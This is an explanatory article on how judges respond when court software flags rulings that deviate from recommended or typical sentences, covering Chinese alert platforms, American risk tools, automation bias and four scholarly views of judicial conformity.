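# How judges respond when AI systems flag deviations from recommended rulings

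## What a deviation flag is and how a court uses one

A deviation flag, or deviation alert, is a notice that a judge's draft or final ruling differs from the outcome a computer system proposes for the case, or falls outside the range of past rulings in comparable cases. The notice may go to the judge, the judge's superiors, or both. Some courts in China use software that issues these flags, mainly for criminal sentences. Many courts in the United States instead give judges a computed estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, often with a recommended decision. Some American jurisdictions also ask judges who depart from the recommendation to give a reason.

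Chinese systems flag deviations, while most American tools only show a recommendation. However, in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on how computed advice affects judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe the literature on risk tools as overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States. Much of the evidence therefore concerns recommendations and bears on flags only indirectly. A judge who ignores a recommendation that nobody follows up might act differently if the court president were notified of the departure.

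### Scores, recommendations and notices

A risk score is a number that predicts an outcome such as rearrest or a missed court date, and it doesn't include a proposed ruling. A recommendation is the ruling or sentencing range a system proposes for the case, such as release without bail or 10 to 14 months in prison.

A predictive model produces a probability, such as a 65 per cent chance that an arrestee will reoffend, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which that probability counts as "high risk". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a normative choice that data cannot settle. A lower cut-off identifies more of the people who will reoffend, but it also labels more people high risk who would not. Officials then attach a recommended decision to each risk category.

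A deviation is a ruling that differs from the recommendation or falls outside the range of comparable past rulings. A deviation flag is the notice that reports it. Unlike a score, the flag concerns the judge's conduct rather than the defendant's, and it can be issued only once there is at least a draft ruling to compare. A deviation is an override only if the judge saw the recommendation and ruled against it.

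### The systems in use

Most American risk tools are simple statistical scales, although people often discuss them as artificial intelligence. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which courts use before trial, weights nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a long-established method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded them to whole numbers for easy scoring. The company behind COMPAS, another prominent tool, has published little about how it works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one modern machine-learning tool in use in this field, a decision aid at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines many decision trees. One likely reason is that the tools have few inputs, such as age, criminal history, pending charges and employment,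 while complex models help most with richer data.

Chinese tools are mostly based on past judgments. A district court in Shandong province introduced sentencing software as early as 2006, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas* (2025). In some later programs, a judge in a drunk-driving case selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the software shows the average sentence in similar past cases, which the judge may disregard. This is a form of similar-case retrieval, the Chinese practice of searching for comparable past judgments, by hand or by software, before ruling. A platform at the high court of Jiangsu province also compares the predicted sentence with the actual one and issues a warning when the gap exceeds a fixed limit. According to a 2023 report on court digitisation cited in Sprick's *AI for China's Courts*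 (2026), more than 97 per cent of Chinese courts had automatic case suggestions and 91 per cent had sentencing software.

The newer Chinese tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Shenzhen's courts put a language-model system into service in June 2024, and the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest, introduced its own legal language model that November. The Shenzhen system had reached more than 700,000 cases by the end of August 2026, according to *从辅助办案到数智原生* (吴, 2026), a report in the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. It is mainly used for drafting. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes a fixed order of work in Shenzhen, in which the judge reaches an initial decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text. A court can therefore use a language model without flagging deviations, which can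 be done with just an average and a cut-off.

### Five choices behind any flag

Whatever software a court buys, someone has to decide several things before a flag can appear, including what baseline a ruling is compared with, how large a deviation triggers a flag, when the flag appears, who sees it, and what happens to a judge who keeps the ruling anyway.

The baseline is what the system compares a ruling with, such as past sentences, a predicted risk or a written guideline. According to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), some Chinese criminal courts estimate the "social harm" of a case from similar cases against other defendants, whereas American tools predict what the same defendant will do next. A baseline of past sentences measures how far a judge departs from colleagues, so if those colleagues have been too harsh, a correct, milder ruling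 will look like the anomaly. The comparison also depends on who decides which cases are "similar". Luo (2026) writes in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, a study that draws on fieldwork and court documents, that in Chinese courts this is often decided by internal court authorities rather than by law.

The threshold is the size or kind of deviation that triggers the notice. A tighter threshold flags more bad rulings, but also more good ones. Jiangsu's platform uses a fixed threshold. In the city of Yibin, each court can decide in advance which kinds of case the system will flag, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China’s Smart Court Systems*.

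Timing matters because of anchoring, the tendency for a number people have already seen to influence their later estimates. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (European Chinese Law Research Hub, 2026) reports from fieldwork that prosecutors in Shanghai who saw the system's proposed sentence first found it very hard to move away from it, even when the details of the case might have called for a different one. A judge who sees a notice only after drafting a ruling can form an independent view first. But many courts give a recommendation at the start and a warning at the end, and the late warning then does nothing to undo the anchoring effect of the recommendation.

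A deviation flag may go only to the judge. *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*, by Meng Yu and Guodong Du in The Diplomat, describes a Chinese design in which the warning goes automatically to the judge's superiors and prompts them to begin trial supervision, meaning oversight of individual cases by court leaders and higher courts. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 guidance on AI lists deviation warnings under court management, separately from the tools that help a judge handle a case.

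A judge who persists after a flag may face no further requirement, have to give a written reason, or need a superior's approval. Luo found that judges must justify deviations to court leadership before they can proceed.

A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is an example of these choices outside the courts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a tool that shows the hotline's call workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible maltreatment. The baseline is a predicted risk, and the worker sees the score before deciding. If the component that predicts a child's removal from home reaches 18, the screen marks the report for investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline.

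### An invented theft

In a hypothetical case, a judge must sentence a thief, and the court's software finds a set of comparable thefts with an average sentence of 12 months and a standard deviation of 3 months. (The standard deviation measures how widely the sentences spread around their average.) The court has set its threshold at two standard deviations, or 6 months, so the system does not flag drafts from 6 to 18 months. The judge drafts a sentence of 20 months, and the system flags it because it is 8 months above the average, or about 2.7 standard deviations.

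The calculation does not settle whether 20 months is the right sentence. If past sentences follow a bell curve, roughly 4.6 per cent of them lie more than two standard deviations from the average, so a thousand ordinary thefts would produce about 45 flags through normal variation alone. The baseline could also be wrong for this thief. Suppose he has stolen from the same elderly neighbour four times. If the software had compared him only with repeat thieves, whose sentences average 17 months with the same spread, it would not have flagged any sentence from 11 to 23 months, including the judge's draft. Under the original baseline, the software would also fail to flag a 12-month sentence for someone who deserved 20, because 12 months is exactly the average.

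If only the judge sees the flag, she rereads the file. She may find that she counted one conviction twice and reduce the sentence to 16 months, or she may find the four thefts from the neighbour and keep it at 20 months. Either way, the review takes her a few minutes, and nobody will ask her about the flag.

If the same flag goes to the court president, keeping the sentence at 20 months becomes harder for the judge, even if 20 months is right. She may have to write a justification, wait for an answer, or defend the sentence in a meeting. If she lowers it to 18 months, the flag disappears, and the final judgment will not show whether she changed her mind about the thief or wanted to avoid the conversation. By the next theft she may know the threshold and draft 18 months from the start. The system will then record no deviation, and anyone who counts flags will miss the effect.

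### Agreement, deference and two opposite errors

This is why the agreement rate, the share of rulings that match the recommendation, is so misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool recommends release for 80 defendants and detention for 20. A judge who never sees the recommendations releases 76 of the 80 and detains 14 of the 20. The agreement rate is 90 per cent, even though the tool has had no influence. If the rate rises to 93 per cent once she can see the recommendations, and no ruling has moved away from the recommendation, the tool has changed three rulings in a hundred.

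Those three are deference, meaning that the recommendation caused the ruling to move towards it. Measuring deference requires comparing a human's decision alone with the same human's decision given the machine's advice, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write as D<sub>H</sub> and D<sub>H+M</sub>. No one can observe both for the same judge and the same case, so researchers must compare groups of cases, ideally with the advice assigned at random.

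Deference can improve a ruling, as it did when the invented judge found the conviction she had counted twice. It becomes a fault when it turns into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of military cadets, distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as the judge would if she cut a deserved 20 months to 18 because of the flag. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came, which is the danger with the 12-month sentence that was not flagged. A court that uses flags to catch mistakes may therefore miss others if judges or presidents come to treat the absence of a flag as approval. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and the user's accountability,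 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Algorithm aversion is the reverse, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on the two developed around different tasks. Work on automation bias came largely from cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a true answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Work on aversion came mostly from forecasting, where even the best model will often be wrong. American risk tools make forecasts, and at least some of these can be checked later, since a released defendant either comes to court or does not. But no later event can show that a 12-month prison sentence was correct and a 20-month one was not. It is therefore hard to say whether a flag is more accurate than the judge, and equally hard to tell whether a judge who rejects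 it is averse to algorithms or has read the file well.

Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations regardless of what the case file shows, so that wrong ones are approved as readily as right ones. A high agreement rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because a judge who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations may have checked them all and found five wrong, or may have checked none and rejected five arbitrarily. To tell these judges apart, a researcher needs cases in which the recommendation is known to be wrong.

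## Four views of what flags do to judges

The judge in the invented theft case may have cut her sentence from 20 months to 18 because she thought again about the thief, or because she wanted to avoid a conversation with the court president. Scholars disagree about which motive is more common, and some would expect a real judge to ignore the flag. They also disagree about whether the shorter sentence was a loss. Their arguments fall into four overlapping groups, roughly labeled conformity, resistance, correction and incentives. A few writers contribute to more than one.

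### Conformity

Luo argues that judges who deviate from the software's recommendation must make the effort to justify it to court leaders, while judges who agree are spared this, which creates "a presumption against independent reasoning". Judges therefore start from the recommended outcome and search for precedents to support it, instead of reasoning from facts and principles. A judge who works this way, like the one who drafts an 18-month sentence from the start, rarely triggers a flag.

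Fan Chuanming (2024), a law scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, offers a longer theory of the same behaviour in *被敞视的法官* (roughly, "the judge in full view"). Court leaders used to approve some rulings in advance and grade finished cases afterwards, using documents that recorded a judge's settled conclusions for both. Now they share an online platform with judges, where they can open a case at any stage and trace each step. A judge cannot tell whether a leader is looking. Fan compares this to the panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed so that unseen guards could watch any inmate at any time, and that the philosopher Michel Foucault later used as a model of modern power. Some court software interrupts a judge only when she breaks a rule or seems likely to. Fan thinks this software also puts pressure on judges it doesn't interrupt, because they know that a supervisor could step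 in.

Visibility matters more because Chinese courts use records of judges' work in decisions about promotion, bonuses and discipline. A judge who thinks economically will therefore limit her own discretion and satisfy the formal standard, which saves time, lets her close more cases and lowers her risk of blame.

Fan accepts consistent rulings that result from sound legal reasoning. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, he holds that judges must work out what purpose a rule serves and then apply, extend or narrow it accordingly. When judges do this well, they may reach similar results, and the law becomes more coherent. If they reach similar results because they fear a bad appraisal, the uniformity is only formal. Fan's companion article on how courts manage trials describes the risk as consistency of policy replacing coherence of principle.

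Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, worries more about "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital". According to The Decoder, Zhang argues that the software pushes a judge's own judgment, experience and training into the background. Zhang accepts that efficiency and fairness may improve somewhat, but expects people to become dependent on the technology.

All of this assumes that the recommended outcome is sometimes wrong, since otherwise conformity would do little harm to defendants. Wang Yijue (2025) defends that assumption in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, an article on sentencing reform, arguing that an accurate prediction of the usual sentence is not necessarily a just sentence. Wang also fears that judges will end up following software that courts bought to assist them.

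### Resistance

Much of the American literature describes judges as harder to influence. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), an interview study of a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania, starts from the fact that such tools only advise. A recommendation can change a ruling only if the judge reads it, understands it and finds it relevant to a question she has not already decided.

Many judges also think their job is to use discretion. One told Pruss that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot", and others doubted that any formula could account for the person in front of them. But Pruss attributes judges' disregard for the advice more to how officials designed and introduced the tool than to distrust of algorithms. Most of the judges she spoke to wanted more data, but not the kind this tool gave them. It advised them when to seek more information, usually a background report on the defendant,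 and they already had settled habits about that. Many did not know where on the form the advice appeared.

So resistance in this sense may just mean that judges deviate about as often as they would have without the flags, with no defiance or overrides.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that a judge might be right to deviate because she may notice things the tool has no data on, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But her own tiredness or the defendant's manner may also sway her, so they do not assume that overrides improve rulings. In their review, they conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most, and that judges do not seem to use them as a substitute for thinking. They caution that the good studies cover only a few tools.

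This reasoning may extend to flags that a superior reads. Pruss discusses research by the sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin on the police and the criminal courts. They found the strongest resistance where managers could also use the software to monitor staff, who responded by dragging their feet or spoiling the data. Pennsylvania's tool did not monitor judges, so Pruss could not observe this there. In a court with deviation flags, a judge of this kind might select whichever case factors brought the software's range up to her draft ruling. The system would then record agreement, just as it would if she had changed her ruling to fit the range.

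### Correction

Luo and Fan want to protect the judge's own reasoning, while supporters of correction focus on the rulings it produces. If two thieves did the same thing and one serves four months longer because a different judge heard the case, these supporters don't think judicial independence justifies the difference.

This is close to the official Chinese position. Du (2019), in *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases*, explains that the Supreme People's Court wants judges to apply the criteria used in earlier cases from their own court and higher courts, and in other cases that can serve as guidance. The court promoted this policy as a way to supervise trials, and made similar-case retrieval compulsory. It also expects software to even out practice across regions that differ greatly in development and income. Chen, in *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, reports that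 Xu Jianfeng, who directs the court's information centre, describes a system that recommends laws, drafts documents and corrects what it identifies as human errors in a verdict. But the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026).

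Wu Yuhao of Peking University makes a more detailed case for correction in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (2021), an article on the limits of sentencing discretion. Wu gives three reasons to worry about differences between judges. First, punishment should fit the crime, and the judge's identity is not part of the crime. Second, a defendant who realises that his sentence depended partly on the judge may stop accepting it as deserved, which makes him harder to reform. Third, the public may lose confidence that the law is stable.

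Wu also thinks sentences should vary, because judges have to weigh individual circumstances. He proposes comparing each judge with "collective experience", his term for the average and spread of sentences among judges who work in the same region, at the same level of court, on similar cases. He thinks supervisors should respect the discretion of judges near the average, and identify and correct the few who are far from it. The distance that calls for correction depends on policy.

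Wu himself raises the obvious objection that an average shows what judges do, not what they ought to do. He replies that similar cases deserve similar sentences, so sentences ought to cluster, and that where they cluster is informative. Chinese guidelines let a judge add between 10 and 40 per cent to a repeat offender's sentence. Suppose that repeat offending becomes less of a problem and most judges move towards 10 per cent. A judge who still adds 40 per cent is within the guideline but has missed a change that her colleagues noticed.

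The reply works only if the colleagues noticed it for themselves. If they moved towards 10 because software flagged anything higher, the average reflects the software much more than crime. Luo and Fan therefore pose a problem for Wu even on his own terms, because widespread conformity would gradually spoil the baseline he relies on.

Wu's scheme also differs from a flag on a single draft because it measures a judge's average over many cases, after adjusting for the circumstances of each offence. He worries most about judges who are unusually harsh or lenient across several kinds of crime. An unusual offender may explain one long sentence but is unlikely to explain fifty. Wu also says supervisors should publish the method, tell judges that they are using it, hear their objections and interview them before reaching a conclusion, and never rely on the algorithm alone. A court that flags one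 draft and reports it to supervisors shares his suspicion of outliers but lacks most of these protections.

Economists who compare judges with algorithms support the premise that judges often err, but they measure error against what defendants later do. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and later Ashesh Rambachan, asked whether judges correctly predict which defendants will miss court or offend again. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of this work, judges give too much weight to striking facts such as the current charge, and they apply standards of risk inconsistently. This approach can reveal errors shared by a whole court, which Wu's method could not detect.

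### Incentives

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, separates a tool's prediction from its recommendation. The prediction gives the judge information, while the recommendation can also change how much people blame the judge if the ruling goes wrong.

Consider an American judge who must decide whether to demand money bail, a payment that a defendant has to make before leaving jail. If she demands none and the defendant is arrested again, everyone can see her mistake. If she demands money and he stays in jail because he cannot pay, nobody can show that he would have behaved well outside. Albright's model has her compare two expected costs. She demands money when

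*p*<sub>m</sub> × *c*<sub>m</sub> > *p*<sub>d</sub> × *c*<sub>d</sub>

where *p*<sub>m</sub> is the chance that the defendant misses court or faces a new arrest if she asks for no money, *c*<sub>m</sub> is the blame she would then suffer, *p*<sub>d</sub> is the chance that money bail keeps him in jail, and *c*<sub>d</sub> is the cost to her of jailing him.

In an example with invented values, a judge estimates a 20 per cent chance of misconduct if she is lenient, and being blamed for it would be a loss of 10 to her. Leniency therefore has an expected loss of 2. Money bail has a 50 per cent chance of leading to detention, which she counts as a loss of 2, so its expected loss is 1 and she demands money. The legislature then recommends release for defendants like this one. If he offends, she can point to the recommendation, so her loss from blame falls from 10 to 4. The expected loss from leniency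 falls to 0.8, and she releases him, although she still estimates his risk at 20 per cent.

Albright contrasts this view with the usual assumption that a recommendation only conveys a prediction. If that assumption were right, a judge who already knew the defendant's risk level would learn nothing from the recommendation and would rule as before. Albright's evidence from Kentucky, where courts had risk levels before they had recommendations, favours the explanation based on blame.

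Conversely, a judge who departs from a recommendation exposes herself to more criticism than if she had received no recommendation. After a Milwaukee prosecutor's office sought low bail for a man who went on to commit a lethal crime, the prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

Albright writes about recommendations, but the reasoning also applies to flags, which can have bad consequences for a judge who deviates even if the ruling never goes wrong. Those consequences depend on who reads the flag, so the same software could produce deference in one court and have no effect in another. China's rule that only judges bear responsibility complicates this, because a judge who follows bad advice cannot formally blame the software. She may still prefer that risk to explaining why she ignored a warning.

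Like Albright, Fan reasons from a judge's self-interest, but Fan thinks constant visibility changes how judges understand their work. In Albright's model, the effect lasts only as long as the consequences for the judge do. The model also doesn't treat deference as a fault, since a recommendation can protect a judge from blame for a good decision as well as a bad one.

### Where the four views part

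The views answer four questions differently. Not every writer addresses all four, so some entries below are inferences from a writer's reasoning rather than explicit forecasts.

| | Conformity | Resistance | Correction | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do judges follow? | Yes, often before any flag appears | Seldom, and many never read the advice | Most stay near the norm, but outliers persist until someone acts | It varies from court to court |
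| Does the cost of deviating move them? | Yes, and it changes how they reason | Little, and close monitoring leads to evasion | Yes, so courts should press outliers harder | Yes, it is the main cause |
| Who is right when judge and system differ? | Often the judge, above all in unusual cases | Sometimes the judge, who has facts the tool lacks | Usually the system | Either, because blame does not track accuracy |
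| Do judges notice a wrong recommendation? | Less and less, as they stop reasoning independently | Often, if they read it at all | Not reliably, so supervisors must check too | Perhaps, but they act on it only if overriding is cheap |

A falling number of flags is weak evidence that judges are following the recommendations. Luo would read it as surrender by judges, the Supreme People's Court would read it as progress, and Brayne and Christin would ask whether judges had learned to enter their cases differently.

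To isolate how the consequences of deviating affect rulings, a researcher needs a court where those consequences change while judges' information stays the same. If rulings then change, that would support Albright's explanation and weaken the case for resistance. If the consequences are later removed and judges keep drafting to the old threshold, that would support Fan's view.

It is harder to say who is right, because the answer depends on the baseline. Zhou Shaohua (2020), in *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视*, an article on the Chinese ideal of equal judgments in equal cases, argues that no two cases are identical. Zhou separates unjustified disparities from reasonable differences by asking whether the punishment is proportionate to the crime. A flag cannot make that distinction, because it measures only how far a ruling is from the recommended one.

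To reject a bad recommendation, a judge has to notice that it is bad and be willing to go against it. The Decoder reports critics' fear that Chinese judges will follow the system to avoid having to challenge it, even where it has picked the wrong cases or laws. If these judges notice the error, training them to look more carefully will not help much, and a court would do better to make it easier to disagree. If they no longer notice it, making disagreement easier will change little, and the court would do better to show the recommendation later.

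## How China's deviation alerts work

Courts in different Chinese provinces have built their own alert platforms, often with local technology companies. Some platforms send alerts to the judge, and others send them to her superiors. The platforms described below date from 2017 or later. By then, judges had gained more power to decide cases alone, and court leaders (presidents, vice-presidents and heads of division) were looking for new ways to supervise them.

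### Why court leaders wanted alerts

Before the reforms, a judge's draft became a valid judgment only when a court leader signed it. According to *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023), junior judges decided routine cases but passed harder ones up to a presiding judge, then to a division meeting, and sometimes to the adjudication committee, the court's highest decision-making body. Leaders could therefore settle cases they had never heard, and they did so largely out of sight, which led to widespread corruption and interference.

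The Communist Party launched a judicial reform agenda in 2014. A 2015 opinion of the Supreme People's Court, a policy document for the lower courts, set out the principle that those who hear a case should decide it and be responsible for it. Leaders lost the power to review or sign judgments in cases they had not heard. Judges became accountable for life for the quality of their cases, and courts had to record any intervention by a leader. According to research that Papagianneas reviews, judges became more willing to resist their superiors, and leaders became more hesitant to intervene because the record might harm their careers.

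But the same opinion required leaders to keep supervising. They could demand a report from the judge in four types of case: group disputes that might affect social stability, difficult cases with a large impact on society, cases that might conflict with a ruling of the same court or a higher one, and cases in which someone had accused the judge of a violation. The third type gives leaders a reason to want deviation alerts, because a leader who no longer reads every draft can't know which ones conflict with earlier rulings, and software can make that comparison.

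The opinion did not explain how leaders should supervise without interfering. Some leaders stopped supervising, while complaining that rulings were becoming inconsistent and that they were missing sensitive cases. In November 2021 the Supreme People's Court listed the measures leaders may take: read the file, attend the hearing, ask the judge to reconsider and report back, or send the case to a meeting of judges or the adjudication committee. These measures do not count as interference if the leader stays within their authority. The list ends with any other "necessary" measure, and leaders may also use the list in cases outside the four types.

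According to Fan, courts have tightened their internal management each time reforms have given judges more power. Since 2023 they have promoted a practice called *yuehe*, in which court leaders once again read and check judges' draft rulings.

Wu Yuhao analysed nearly 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing, covering theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. The identity of the judge explained between 5 and 11 per cent of the variation in sentences, and only a few judges were far from the average. Their deviations are a real problem for the defendants they sentence, but checking every judge's drafts is a broad way to address them.

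Consistency was one aim of the platforms. Papagianneas argues that they also let ordinary cases follow legal rules while allowing leaders to intervene when a case affects the Party's interests. He bases this on court reports and official documents, which show what officials wanted from the technology but not how judges and leaders use it.

### From the case file to a recommended sentence

Shanghai's courts have described their software in unusual detail in a procurement document for the second phase of what they call the "digital court". The first phase began in 2023 with small programs that searched cases for flaws, mainly to help supervisors. The second is meant to help judges while they work. The document specifies what suppliers should build, so it is good evidence of what the courts ordered, but it doesn't show how well the software works.

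Suppose a Shanghai judge has to sentence a drunk driver. The software turns the scanned pages of the file into text, and a language model extracts the facts that matter for this offence, including the driver's blood alcohol level, whether he caused an accident or fled, what kind of road he was on, whether he had a licence, and whether he has confessed or paid compensation. Each fact links back to a page in the file, so the judge can check and correct it. Uncorrected mistakes carry through to the later steps. If the model misses that the driver paid compensation, the recommended sentence will be too high, and the judge will look too lenient if she gives him credit for it.

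The software then searches a national library of guiding and reference cases, scores the cases for similarity, and hides any that score below 70. Cases that match on the facts, the claims and the disputed issues appear first. The judge can read a match next to her own case, with the matching passages highlighted, or run her own search by describing what she wants.

The program sets a base term from the main facts, following national and local sentencing guidelines. It raises the term for aggravating circumstances such as driving without a licence and lowers it for mitigating ones such as surrender, to produce a recommended range. It also compares its result with the sentence the prosecutors have proposed. The judge can change a fact on a calculator and see the new range. For assaults on police officers, the specification also includes an analysis of whether an acquittal is possible and a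 warning about public reaction, which has nothing to do with what the defendant did.

Shanghai compares a prison term mainly with a written guideline, using past cases for reference, while Jiangsu compares it with a predicted sentence. If most judges have moved away from the guideline, a ruling that follows it would count as normal in Shanghai but as a deviation in Jiangsu.

The software calculates the sentencing range automatically after the hearing, so the judge can see it before she writes anything. Another program then writes a first draft of the judgment from the indictment, the prosecutors' proposal and the transcript. If she tells it to take a month off a drunk driver's sentence, it is supposed to keep to the same scale in similar cases. An alert that later checks this draft is therefore partly checking the software's own output.

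### The 2020 rules on similar cases

The search for similar cases also has a legal basis. A 2018 opinion of the Supreme People's Court called for compulsory searches, and in July 2020 the court issued provisional rules on when and how judges must search. A judge must do so if she plans to take the case to a meeting of judges or the adjudication committee, if no clear or settled rule covers it, or if a court leader asks for a search as part of trial supervision. Most routine cases meet none of these conditions.

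Under the rules, a similar case is one that has comparable basic facts, disputed issues and legal questions, and a judgment in effect. The judge starts with the Supreme People's Court's guiding cases, a small set of published rulings. She then searches that court's other cases, those of her provincial high court, and finally those of her own court and the court directly above it. She can stop once she finds a match at one level. Outside the guiding cases, she should prefer rulings from the past three years.

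A judge must follow a guiding case unless newer law or a newer guiding case has superseded it. Other similar cases are only for reference. Where a search is compulsory, she must explain the results either in the panel's deliberations and her report on the case, or in a separate search report. The court keeps the explanation on file. In a search report, she must also state whether she followed the cases she found and explain why.

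These rules rank past rulings by the authority of the court that made them, but an average sentence gives a district court's ruling the same weight as one from the high court. So a judge could follow the most authoritative case exactly and still set off an alert because her colleagues usually give different sentences.

### Measuring the gap

*Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making* proposes a method for finding deviant sentences from the viewpoint of trial supervision. The researchers tested it on 460,486 criminal judgments from 2018, covering 62 charges, from the public website China Judgments Online.

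The researchers took two passages from each judgment, the facts the court had found and the court's reasoning, and trained neural networks to predict the length of the sentence from the text. They built four kinds of network and used one called long short-term memory, or LSTM, to identify deviations. An LSTM reads a text in order and keeps a running memory, which it updates at each word:

*c*<sub>t</sub> = *f*<sub>t</sub> × *c*<sub>t−1</sub> + *i*<sub>t</sub> × *n*<sub>t</sub>

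Here *c*<sub>t−1</sub> is the memory before the word, *n*<sub>t</sub> is the new information from the word, and *c*<sub>t</sub> is the memory afterwards. Each symbol stands for a list of numbers, and those in *f*<sub>t</sub> and *i*<sub>t</sub> lie between 0 and 1. The network learns from examples how to set *f*<sub>t</sub>, which controls how much old memory it keeps, and *i*<sub>t</sub>, which controls how much new information it adds. Keeping old memory helps with long judgments, because a mention of an earlier conviction near the beginning can stay in memory until the network reaches the end and predicts a number of months.

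The difference between the predicted and actual sentence is the gap for that case. To compare charges, the researchers calculated what they call a heterogeneity index:

index for a charge = median size of the gap ÷ median sentence

In an invented example with five cases on the same charge, the judges gave sentences of 6, 10, 12, 14 and 36 months, and the model predicted 7, 9, 12, 16 and 20. The gaps are 1, 1, 0, 2 and 16 months, so the median gap is 1 month. The median sentence is 12 months, so the index is 1 ÷ 12, or about 0.08. If another charge had the same median sentence but gaps of 3, 4, 6, 6 and 8 months, its index would be 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5.

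The first charge scores low even though it includes the most suspicious sentence in either group, 36 months when the model predicted 20. One extreme value barely changes a median, so the index shows which charges produce disagreement between the model and judges. To flag an individual ruling, a court has to look at the gap between the sentence and the prediction and set a limit on it, as Jiangsu's platform does.

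The three charges with the highest index were producing or distributing obscene material for profit, harbouring offenders, and misappropriating funds. The researchers looked more closely at misappropriation. As expected, sentences rose with the amount taken and fell when the defendant confessed. But the effect of using the money for business conflicted with official interpretations of the law. The researchers suggest that this conflict may produce deviant sentences, and also that the offence may vary widely from case to case.

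The index rises if judges are inconsistent, if the crimes differ in ways that justify different sentences, or if the model leaves out something important, and it can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers chose two deviant cases for legal experts to examine, which is a sensible check but far too small to show how often the method would wrongly flag a judge.

A more basic difficulty is that the model uses the judge's own written reasoning to predict her sentence. If she wrongly decides that a defendant did not surrender voluntarily, the model will predict a longer sentence, and her longer sentence will look normal. The method can catch a sentence that doesn't fit the judge's account of the case, but it will often miss a mistake in that account.

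### Who receives the alert

Shanghai's specification lists 160 alert scenarios, each a small program that checks for one situation. Suppliers build them from rules that the courts provide, then test and adjust them. The stated aim of eleven scenarios is to end different criminal punishments for the same kind of case. Five of these cover fines, including those in fraud and tax cases, and two cover suspended sentences for intentional injury and for crimes committed in public office. Others cover drug purity, bans on certain activities in pollution cases, and drunk driving with aggravating circumstances.

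Another 12 scenarios cover slips in criminal judgments, such as a missing fine or a failure to deduct time already spent in custody. Alerts about these slips are much easier to justify, because anyone can confirm that leaving out a compulsory fine is a mistake, while a judge who suspended an unusual sentence may have had a good reason.

The judge handling the case receives these alerts through an on-screen assistant, which also reminds her how many she has not answered. The specification does not require her to write a reason for rejecting an alert. She can mark advice as wrong and choose an explanation, such as an inaccurate match, but this feedback is meant for improving the software.

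A separate check covers the wording of finished documents. If it finds a problem, the system delays sending the document to the parties and suggests a correction, which the judge may accept or ignore. If she does nothing for 24 hours, the system sends the document anyway, so the pressure on her is light.

Shanghai's older "206" system gives warnings about evidence. *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* (Cui, 2017) is the official account, written by the president of the city's high court. The system is named after 6 February 2017, when senior Party officials gave the court the task of building it. The court worked with the police, the prosecutors and the technology company iFlytek, and began a trial run that May. By the end of June the database held 16.95 million items, including about 16 million judgments, and the developers had written evidence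 standards for 18 crimes.

The 206 system checks whether a file meets those standards and whether pieces of evidence contradict each other. It alerts the police, prosecutors and judges working on the case, who would most obviously respond by fixing the file rather than defending a sentence. It also offers similar cases and a reference sentence. Cui hopes the system will prevent wrongful convictions and reduce arbitrary decisions, and argues that software has no desires or feelings that could lead to favouritism. However, the people who choose its standards and past cases do have desires and feelings.

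In Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, the court listed the features that mark the four types of sensitive case. The platform uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to find matching cases, and it sends an alert for each one to a court leader, who must choose a response from a fixed menu. The platform records the leader's reasons for taking up or declining the case, and it also records when the leader doesn't respond. The most sensitive cases also go to the next higher court.

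A leader in Yibin who disagrees with a ruling must send the case to a meeting of judges or the adjudication committee, and may not change the ruling or give the judge oral instructions. If the judge misses a deadline or another procedural step, the platform can freeze the case until she reports to a leader and the leader releases it.

Jiangxi's high court built a similar province-wide platform. It also sends sensitive cases to leaders, who must choose a measure on the platform, and records what they do. When a higher court reverses a ruling, the platform notifies the original judge and asks for a reply. If she objects, the appeal judge can defend the reversal in writing, and a review committee takes up serious disagreements. This process may require a judge to explain herself to another judge after a ruling, but it doesn't involve software predictions.

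Yibin's and Jiangxi's alerts therefore depend mostly on how sensitive a case is. An ordinary theft with an unusual sentence would reach a leader only if the platform treated it as a conflict with earlier rulings. Shanghai's 11 scenarios are closer to a true deviation flag, but the alerts go to the judge. A court that sent alerts like Shanghai's to leaders would have the design that most worries Luo and Fan, and it would need little new technology to do so.

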